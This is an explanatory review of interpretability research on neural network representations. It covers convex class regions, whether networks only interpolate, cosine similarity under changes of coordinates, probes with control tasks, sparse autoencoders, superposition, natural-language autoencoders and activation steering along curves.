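Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether classes form convex regions in models of images, speech, body movement, text and blood cells. They used two scores. For the first, they took two inputs that the network put in the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activation vectors. They ran the rest of the network from each point and counted how often the class stayed the same. For the second, which allows for curved regions, they linked every vector to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through the links from one input to the other, and counted how many vectors along the route belonged to the class. Both scores were far higher than for randomly assigned classes, and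 both generally rose after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task).

Part of that result was inevitable. The final step of a typical classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activation vector, plus a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. If "cat" has the highest score at two activation vectors v and w, it also has the highest score at any mixture tv + (1 − t)w with t between 0 and 1, because each class's score at the mixture is the same weighted average of its scores at v and w. Classes in the last layer are therefore convex along straight lines in any such network, even an untrained one. Classes could have failed to be convex in this sense only in the earlier layers.

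To see whether convexity predicts later learning, Tětková and colleagues compared how convex each class was before fine-tuning with the share of its members that the network recognised afterwards. The correlation was 0.24 when convexity was measured along straight lines and 0.22 when it was measured along routes through neighbours. They call this a strong association, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between classes. It might also arise because some classes are less difficult, and so both more compact before fine-tuning and easier to learn. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), an article from the researchers' university about a later version of the work, presents convexity as "a concrete mechanism for how AI generalises", a much stronger claim than a correlation of that size supports. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep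 Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) found that convexity also correlates with how closely image models match human behaviour. None of these studies tested whether making a region more convex improves learning.

### Do networks only interpolate?

A popular argument against machine creativity is also based on position in the space. It holds that a network can only fill gaps between its training examples, and that anything between those examples is a blend of them, so a network can't make anything new. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) defends a version of this argument. It quotes a 2025 textbook's claim that networks "interpolate well within the space of their training" but extrapolate poorly. It concludes that current AI lacks creative power of its own, but allows that outside constraints can make it more creative within a narrow area.

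The claim that networks succeed only between their training examples is separate from the claim that nothing new can be found there. In the standard mathematical reading of the first claim, "between" means inside the convex hull of the training examples. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, which is the region a tight wrapper around them would enclose. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull of the training examples and extrapolation as prediction outside it.

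On that definition, interpolation almost never happens in high dimensions. Take 1,000 training examples and one new example from the same source, and look at a single coordinate. The new value falls outside the observed range only if it is the smallest or the largest of the 1,001 values, so it falls inside with probability 999/1001. If the d coordinates are independent, the chance of being inside the range on all of them is

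(999/1001)ᵈ

which is about 0.14 for d = 1,000 and 0.00005 for d = 5,000. Lying inside the hull is rarer still, because the hull is only part of the box that these ranges mark out. If the training points sit at the middles of a square's four sides, a new point near a corner is within both ranges but outside the hull.

Coordinates in real data are not independent, which makes a new point more likely to fall inside the hull of the training examples, but not by enough. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. A new point is likely to be inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, or roughly 11 trillion for d = 100. They also tested the vectors of 512 numbers that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes for a standard collection of a million training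 photographs. When they kept 10 of the 512 coordinates at random, 90% of test images were inside the hull. With 20 coordinates 26% were inside, and with 30 only 1% were. Adding the remaining coordinates cannot raise this share, because a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any selection of coordinates. An untrained ResNet-18 gave 91%, 30% and 3%, so training did almost nothing to bring new images inside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a learned space of 64 dimensions.

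If interpolation means staying inside the hull, the first claim is false, because image classifiers extrapolate nearly every time they run and are usually right. But this is a poor argument for creativity. Suppose we take 1,000 photographs of 5,000 pixels each and add faint random noise to one of them. The weighted averages of 1,000 points fill at most 999 dimensions, so the noisy copy is practically certain to lie outside the hull, yet nobody would call it a new picture. Being outside the hull is so common in high dimensions that it can't distinguish an invention from a slightly noisy copy.

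### Interpolation along a curve

Defenders of the argument can reply that they meant interpolation in the network's learned space, or along a manifold within it, rather than along straight lines in pixel space. The ResNet-18 figures count against the learned-space version if "between" still means inside the convex hull. The manifold version is more plausible. Each month on the circle of months lies outside the hull of the other eleven, but April is still between March and May along the circle.

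Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional manifold, a curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that keeping new points inside the hull still took exponentially more samples as the number of those dimensions grew. They conclude that a low-dimensional manifold doesn't help. The example of the months suggests instead that the hull is a bad definition of "between" for curved data.

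Some smooth surface passes through any finite set of points, so anyone who chooses the manifold after seeing an output can always claim that the output lies on it. A testable version of the manifold claim would specify the layer, fit the manifold to training vectors alone and set in advance how close the neighbours on either side of a new input must be. It would predict high accuracy for inputs between close neighbours and lower accuracy in the gaps and beyond the ends of the training data. If accuracy were the same everywhere, interpolation would not be the explanation.

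*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) describes a method that could help measure how many dimensions an image classifier needs. It inserts an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to restore it) after the 128-unit layer that precedes the classifier's decision. If the classifier performs just as well on vectors restored from k numbers, then those k numbers hold the information it needs, and researchers can look for interpolation in that smaller space. Whether they find it may depend on k. In the ResNet-18 data, the share of images inside the hull fell sharply between 10 and 30 coordinates, and Ansuini and colleagues estimated dimensions within that range, from 12 to 25, for last hidden layers.

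Even if a network's activations for a new input lie between its activations for training examples, its output may not lie between known outputs. The midpoint of two activation vectors usually doesn't produce the midpoint of the two outputs, because the later layers are nonlinear. A language model also writes one token at a time, so a thousand ordinary continuations can produce a text that nobody has written, much as familiar chess moves can add up to a game that nobody has played. AI-found proofs of open problems are a hard case for the view that networks only interpolate, because its defenders would have to show that each proof lies between known ones by a measure chosen beforehand.

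### The same outputs in other coordinates

All of these measurements assume that the coordinates mean something, and that assumption is weaker than it looks. Take the activation vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 and they seem unrelated. Suppose the next step multiplies them by a matrix W. Now stretch the first axis by 3, which gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), and divide the first column of W by 3 to compensate. Every output of the network is exactly as before, but the cosine similarity is now

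(9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer 0 to 0.8. Yao and colleagues made this point about queries and keys in attention, and it applies wherever one part of a network can undo what another part does.

Training does settle on one version, but sometimes for reasons unrelated to meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for simple linear models of the type that recommends films. Such a model multiplies two learned tables to predict what a user will like. Training also penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies to the product of the tables, training leaves the scale of each coordinate undetermined, and different scales give different cosine similarities but the same recommendations. For a full-sized model, one choice of scales makes the similarity between any two different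 items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, the cosine similarities are fixed, partly by that choice of penalty.

A cosine similarity between two representations means little without the model's average for unrelated inputs. In large language models, Schulte and Rügamer measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different prompts and got about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral but about 0.8 in Pythia. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be remarkable in Llama or Mistral but ordinary in Pythia.

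Identifiability theory studies how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations. For a broad family that includes standard language models, two models with exactly the same output probabilities must have representations related by a linear change of coordinates, provided that their vectors are varied enough. In practice, different models' output probabilities are only ever close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, and still have representations that no linear change of coordinates can align. They also observed this in models trained on small photographs. They then constructed a stricter distance between outputs under which closeness does guarantee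 similar representations, so whether similar behaviour implies similar geometry depends on how one measures behaviour. Kumar and colleagues' pairs of image-drawing networks, which have the same output but very different internal representations, are a related case.

Some quantities do survive a change of coordinates. The table assumes that the next layer compensates, so that the outputs stay the same.

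| Quantity | Rotating the space, or scaling all axes equally | Stretching one axis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two vectors | Survives rotation only | Can change |
| Cosine similarity | Survives | Can change |
| Shares of variance in PCA | Survive | Can change |
| Two-neighbour estimate of dimension | Survives | Can change |
| Convexity along routes through neighbours | Survives | Can change |
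| Convexity along straight lines | Survives | Survives |
| Being inside the convex hull | Survives | Survives |
| Equal steps, as in "man" to "woman" and "king" to "queen" | Survive | Survive |
| True dimension, and whether a curve closes into a loop | Survive | Survive |

The idea that a concept is a direction holds up better under stretching than measuring concepts by angle does. After a stretch, the step from "man" to "woman" still equals the step from "king" to "queen", although the angle between "man" and "woman" may change. The circle of months may become an ellipse, but it is still a loop.

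One way round the problem is to define distance by what the network does with a vector. Mabrok does this for the final layer of a language model, which turns a vector h into a probability p(t) for each possible next token t by way of a score wₜ · h plus a constant. The squared length of a small step δ is then

Σₜ p(t) (wₜ · δ − m)², where m = Σₜ p(t) (wₜ · δ)

This is the variance of the change in scores, with likely tokens counting for more. Stretching an axis and adjusting the weights wₜ to compensate leaves every product wₜ · δ unchanged, so the length stays the same too. The drawback is that two vectors that give the same next-token prediction are at distance zero, even if one comes from a sonnet and the other from a tax form.

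## Probes that read concepts out of activations

Distances and dimensions describe how activation vectors are arranged, but not what information they contain. To test for a particular piece of information, researchers train a probe, a simple model that tries to predict it from a layer's vectors alone. If a probe keeps working in unfamiliar situations, the network may represent those situations in the same terms as familiar ones, which would help explain why its outputs there make sense.

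### Fitting a linear probe

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = σ(v · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation vector, v is a vector with one weight per coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The probe classifies an input as "yes" when p is above one half, so its decision boundary is flat, and the "yes" inputs lie on the side that v points towards.

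Researchers run labelled inputs through the network and record h for each one, without changing the network's weights. They adjust v and b in small steps to reduce the average error, where the error is −log p for an input labelled "yes" and −log(1 − p) for one labelled "no". Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on labelled inputs they set aside beforehand.

A probe can score perfectly on its training examples without having found a concept. Suppose there are 3,000 sentences, each with an activation vector hᵢ of 4,096 numbers, and someone labels the sentences by tossing a coin. A probe with weights v and bias b fits the labels perfectly if v · hᵢ + b equals 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". That is 3,000 equations with 4,097 unknowns (the 4,096 entries of v, plus b). A solution exists as long as the vectors are in general position, meaning that they don't line up in some special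 way. The probe can therefore score 100% on these sentences, but it would be right only about half the time on new sentences labeled the same way.

### Random labels as a control

Even a high score on new sentences may have a boring explanation. Many English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word it is looking at may simply memorise the answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the usual set of 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They defined

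selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real grammar task and by more than 21 points on the nonsense task, so its extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorising. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4.

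*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that looked the least selective on random tags, although other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper objects to the random-label method's assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, because a vector that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random tag easy to learn. The ELMo results fit this objection, since the same kind of probe scored about 65% on random tags in the second layer and 71% in the first.

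Low selectivity is therefore inconclusive, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says. The review takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too generous unless the control rules out the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict which activation vectors from a written chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model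 and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Present but unused

Even when a probe passes every control, the network may never use the information the probe recovers. The circle of months has the same limitation. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, (a, b), and the next layer multiplies a by 1 and b by 0. A probe can recover b perfectly from the first layer's output, but b has no effect on anything the network does.

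Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether a model uses the information a feature represents. The feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will change the model's behaviour.

### Chess from a shuffled start

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, looks for human concepts in a chess network, using both familiar and unfamiliar positions. The network has 270 million weights and plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. It plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. The six concepts include control of the centre and knight outposts (knights that pawns protect deep in enemy territory). The standard chess positions came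 from an existing collection sorted by concept, and experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions.

The team trained three kinds of probe on four of the network's 18 layers. The best results came from a method that other researchers developed for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It searches for a direction along which boards with the concept score higher than boards without it. On standard chess, it reached 85.7% accuracy for pawn play in the centre. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, compared with about 50% for guessing.

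Lomasov and colleagues found that probes trained on standard chess did worse on Chess960. A linear probe for knight outposts fell from 79.6% to 67.9%, while one for control of the centre fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but its detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

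The results can also be read more favourably. The two simpler methods still scored between 63% and 77% on Chess960, so some of what they learned from standard boards carried over. The probes may also account for part of the drop, since they too were trained without shuffled boards. Linear probes trained only on Chess960 did even worse, which the team suggests is because these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation could be that 240 examples are too few for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

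A larger worry is that the two simpler methods read the vector at the point in the network's input that contains its chosen move. If that move pushes a b-pawn, the vector strongly suggests the concept "advancement of a/b/c pawns", even if the network has no such concept. Comparing boards on which the same kind of piece moves would help rule this out, but the study reports no control tasks.

The paper describes the decline in deeper layers as a drift towards "alien" thinking, but the cause might be much more ordinary. The last layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that is no longer needed or store it in a form that these probes can't read.

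### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can make accurate predictions in new situations without using the concepts a human expert would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. For solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. These predictions were novel and correct, but that leaves open whether the network used anything like Newton's law of gravity to make them.

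Vafa's team argue that ordinary probes can't show which description of a situation a network uses, because many different descriptions may be readable from the same vectors. Results also depend on how researchers define what the probe looks for. In networks trained on the board game Othello, probes gave different results when pieces were labelled by colour than when they were labelled by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

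A network that already represents the masses and distances in a solar system should need only a few examples to learn a quantity that depends on them. The team tested this by training the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then using software to find a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The resulting formulas were nonsense, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

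This test may be a little unfair. When a sun is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the training data contained little information about that part of the formula. But that doesn't obviously explain why distance is missing from three of the five formulas.

The Othello experiments avoid this problem, because the moves determine the board completely. The team gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks on a small sample, and checked whether they gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 after training on Othello games and 0.71 without that training. The trained transformer chose legal moves about 90% of the time, but it had not learned to treat identical boards alike in a new task.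 The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves, which they had never needed to tell apart to predict what could come next.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to emerge in the network, and compares the network to Kepler, who could describe orbits as ellipses without knowing what caused them. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that any particular concept explains a network's novel outputs. The network's accuracy on new solar systems also did not reveal the limits on what else it could do.

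### Finding features without labels

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this by learning a long list of directions from the activation vectors themselves, without any labels. The list is usually much longer than the vectors. For each direction j, the autoencoder first computes a strength, then rebuilds the vector from the directions:

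zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + cⱼ)

ĥ = d₀ + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

In the first formula, eⱼ and cⱼ determine when direction j switches on. In the second, dⱼ is the direction itself, with length 1, and d₀ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy. The second penalizes each zⱼ in proportion to its strength, so that most of them end up at zero, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Researchers then collect the inputs that activate a direction most strongly, ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common, and use the answer to label that "feature".

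A small example shows why these features may not be ones the network uses. Suppose the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (3, 4). The autoencoder can describe the vector exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of the third, with a penalty of 5λ. It will use the third direction because the penalty is lower, but the network's next layer may well process the two coordinates separately and never use that direction.

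Curves are harder to capture because no single direction can follow a bend, so the autoencoder has to cover a curve with many directions, each for a short stretch. Goodfire found that an autoencoder had split the curve of words that rhyme to varying degrees with "-ore" into 23 features. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", human evolutionary history, right triangles and the boundaries between web-page tags. The autoencoder has more than 31,000 features and doesn't show that these 23 belong together, or that the network has arranged the words by sound. Someone who already had the 23 labels side by side might notice how often "or" comes up.

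In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals, countries and days of the week in four language models. They picked points from each candidate region, inserted them into the model and checked whether it wrote about the concept. Flat regions that could lie anywhere in the space worked more reliably than single directions or flat regions through the origin. The advantage came mostly from where the regions were centred, which a list of directions does not specify.

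Finding clear features doesn't show that a network has learned much. Words repeat in text, and even a network with random weights assigns the same starting vector to every occurrence of a word. An autoencoder could therefore find a clear "corporate" feature in an untrained network. Researchers can control for this by running the autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network. Only features missing from that copy would be evidence of training.

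### The dispute over superposition

The main reason for using sparse autoencoders is a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units of a layer). Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, each of their readings is only about 0.5 instead of 1. Packing concepts this way is worthwhile when they are rare enough that they seldom occur together, and small networks trained on artificial data learn to do it.

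In large networks, the evidence for superposition came mostly from polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues write that "ample evidence" supports superposition. But the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. If two concepts lie along the diagonals of a plane whose axes are two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

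In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had largely misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. The network was thought to be storing the car information there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. When Cammarata retrained the classifier with newer design features but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than to arbitrary mixtures.

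The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately), and about 7% more had two related functions. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to neighbouring cases. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

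The InceptionV1 result is the stronger of the two because it comes from a proper experiment, which changed the design while keeping size and data fixed. The language-model percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses a rater looks at, as Cammarata acknowledges. A generous rater can find a connection between almost any two things, so it would help to have people label real neurons and artificial mixtures of neurons without knowing which is which.

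Even if most neurons each represent a single concept, superposition could still exist elsewhere in a language model. Each layer usually has several times as many neurons as the model's main stream of computation has dimensions, and every layer writes to that stream. If most of those neurons represent different concepts, the stream may have to carry more concepts than it has dimensions. Many sparse autoencoders work on this stream, so they could still be needed.

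### Activations described in sentences

A newer method replaces the list of directions with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. The first receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions and trains the second to make better ones. The score is

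1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss a fair amount.

The text can score well without being readable, and some early runs drifted into gibberish. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. To check whether the descriptions contained a secret code, they paraphrased them, translated them into French and shuffled their order. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

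In one of their examples, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the vector at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the team changed the description to one about a mouse and adjusted the vector to match, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd. The couplet came from published research on an earlier model, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. The edit still shows that the vector influenced a word several steps ahead, and an account of how models compose new text would need to include that influence.

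The descriptions also contain many made-up claims. One description, generated from a passage about Korean royal records, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more reliable. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

The part that writes the descriptions is an entire language model, which makes it an extremely powerful probe in Hewitt and Liang's terms. It could infer things from a vector that the original model never computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those by other means. They did so when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native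 Russian speaker, and the team then found faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but the answers were still in a foreign language.

### Words and their roles

A list of features doesn't explain how a network represents who did what to whom, and neither does a loose description. If the vector for a sentence were just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. This matters for novelty because most new sentences are rearrangements of familiar words.

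McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an idea that Paul Smolensky, one of the team, had published in 1990. Each word, or "filler", has a vector f, and each position, or "role", has a vector r. The formula for the whole is

h ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ means the table formed by multiplying each number in f by each number in r. The matrix W and the constant b turn the summed table into a vector of the right size. For example, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" be (1, 3), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), while "dogs chase cats" uses the same words and roles but gives a different table, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1).

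The researchers choose the roles, then fit the word vectors, role vectors, W and b so that the formula matches a network's activation vectors as closely as possible. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the output is still correct. This test can easily fail. For small networks that reverse lists of letters, roles that counted positions from the left gave poor results, while roles that counted from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten networks.

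The team's largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six kinds of task in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each problem with vectors from the formula. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit a single part of a problem. In −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the vectors should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked about 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%. Moving a word to a new role worked well only when the team also edited the vectors of other words, so the model seems to spread information about structure across the sentence.

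*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the same formula to derive several existing interpretability methods. A good fit is limited evidence, though, because the researchers supplied the roles themselves, and a formula with richer roles than the network uses can fit just as well.

The experiment most relevant to novelty tested the formula on combinations that were left out when fitting it. For networks that handle lists, for instance, the team fitted the formula without any lists that had the letter C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the networks had a separate, unrelated code for every pair of letter and position, the formula could place the unfamiliar letters only by chance, which with three letters would be right one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all of the networks, including GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.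 The networks therefore build their codes for combinations from reusable parts.

However, the team withheld these combinations only from the formula, and the networks could have learned them in training. When researchers withhold combinations from the networks themselves, the networks often perform poorly. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop the systematic code only for combinations in its training data.

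Their example is a table of word vectors. Even if king − man + woman points to the right place for "queen", nothing would move the vector for "queen" there if the word never occurred in the training text. When Karkada and colleagues erased the direct evidence about pairs of months, the months' vectors still formed a circle because each month still occurred with thousands of other words. The role-and-filler formula can specify the vector for "hedgehog" as an object, but the network has to compute that vector, and McCoy's team leaves open how networks do this.

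## Experiments that move activations and watch the output

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the activation vector while the network is running and see what happens to the output. If the next layer multiplies one of the vector's numbers by zero, for instance, changing that number from 2 to 100 doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use it.

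Editing a network's activations also shows what caused a change in the output, because the input stays fixed and the experimenter changes one vector. If we only observe the network, changing a sentence about Monday to one about Tuesday alters thousands of numbers inside it together, and any of them could be responsible for the new output.

### Moving along a line or a curve

The usual form of steering starts from two sets of inputs, such as false and true statements. Researchers average the activation vectors for each set, which gives h̄_A and h̄_B, and add a multiple of the difference to the vector h of a new input:

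h′ = h + α(h̄_B − h̄_A)

Setting α = 1 moves the average A vector exactly onto the average B vector. Smaller positive values move it part of the way there in a straight line.

If a concept's vectors lie on a curve, researchers can instead fit a smooth curve γ through the averages for several values, such as the twelve months, and move along it from position u₀ to position u₁:

h′ = h + γ(u₁) − γ(u₀)

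*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators in this way, shows that steering along a straight line is a special case. If γ(u) = c + uw, moving from u₀ to u₁ changes the activation by (u₁ − u₀)w, so equal changes in u shift the activation equally anywhere on the line.

The circle of months shows the difference between moving in a straight line and moving along the arc. If January is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the months are 30 degrees apart, April is at (0, 1) and July is at (−1, 0). The straight-line midpoint between January and July is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, where no month lies. The straight-line midpoint between January and April is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, 0.71 from the centre. The midpoint along the arc from January to April is (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle between February and March.

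Whether activations move in a straight line or follow the shape of the space matters only where the space is curved. *PersonaManifold* (2026) compares these two routes between personas that a language model can adopt. For some pairs of personas, the straight route crosses regions that correspond to no persona, and the model becomes incoherent there. For other pairs, the two routes are nearly the same.

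### A car that jumps

In the simulated car experiment from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used a network that turned each image into a vector of 64 numbers, from which it predicted the next image. They recorded these vectors during 100 simulated drives, averaged them by the car's position and fitted a curve through the averages. They then moved a vector in 20 steps from a position low in the valley to one near the top of the hill.

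The car climbed smoothly when the activations followed the curve, but when they followed the straight line, it became blurred or seemed to be in several places, and then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some straight paths run into a different part of the curve, and the car then suddenly appears at the position which that part represents. This can happen because the curve folds back on itself, so distant positions sometimes have nearby vectors.

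The team also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along this curve and distances along a second curve, fitted to the network's "behaviour". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated the behaviour from how close each image's vector was to the average vector for each position, so both curves come from the same vectors. The predicted images are better evidence, and they show that the curve gives good control over the car. But the team fitted the curve to positions the car had already visited, so the experiment provides little evidence about novelty.

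### Weekdays and beliefs

Wurgaft and colleagues call movement along a fitted curve "manifold steering", and they also tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the vectors at layer 28 of 32 for questions with the same answer. When they moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved along the straight line instead, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days. In some of their tests, unrelated words together got more probability near the midpoint than any single possible answer.

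To measure how natural the outputs were, the team compared them with the model's ordinary answers. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when they are identical. Averaged along the path, the distance to the nearest ordinary output was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For months, the figures were 0.36 and 1.09. The team also worked backwards, searching for activation vectors that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line does.

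Steering activations in a straight line can also change properties that researchers meant to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the curve's mean and spread. The team then took vectors for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. This could bring the predicted mean to 500, but the spread grew well beyond its original value of 100. Moving the vectors along a fitted curve kept the spread close to 100.

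A wide spread can also occur without an edit. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from around 300 to around 700, the model's own predictions widened for a while before narrowing again. The straight edit is a mistake only if the goal is to change the mean and nothing else.

Both studies relied on knowing how the concept's values were ordered. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns suitable paths without labelled averages or a prescribed circle or line, which would be useful for concepts whose shape nobody knows in advance.

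### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

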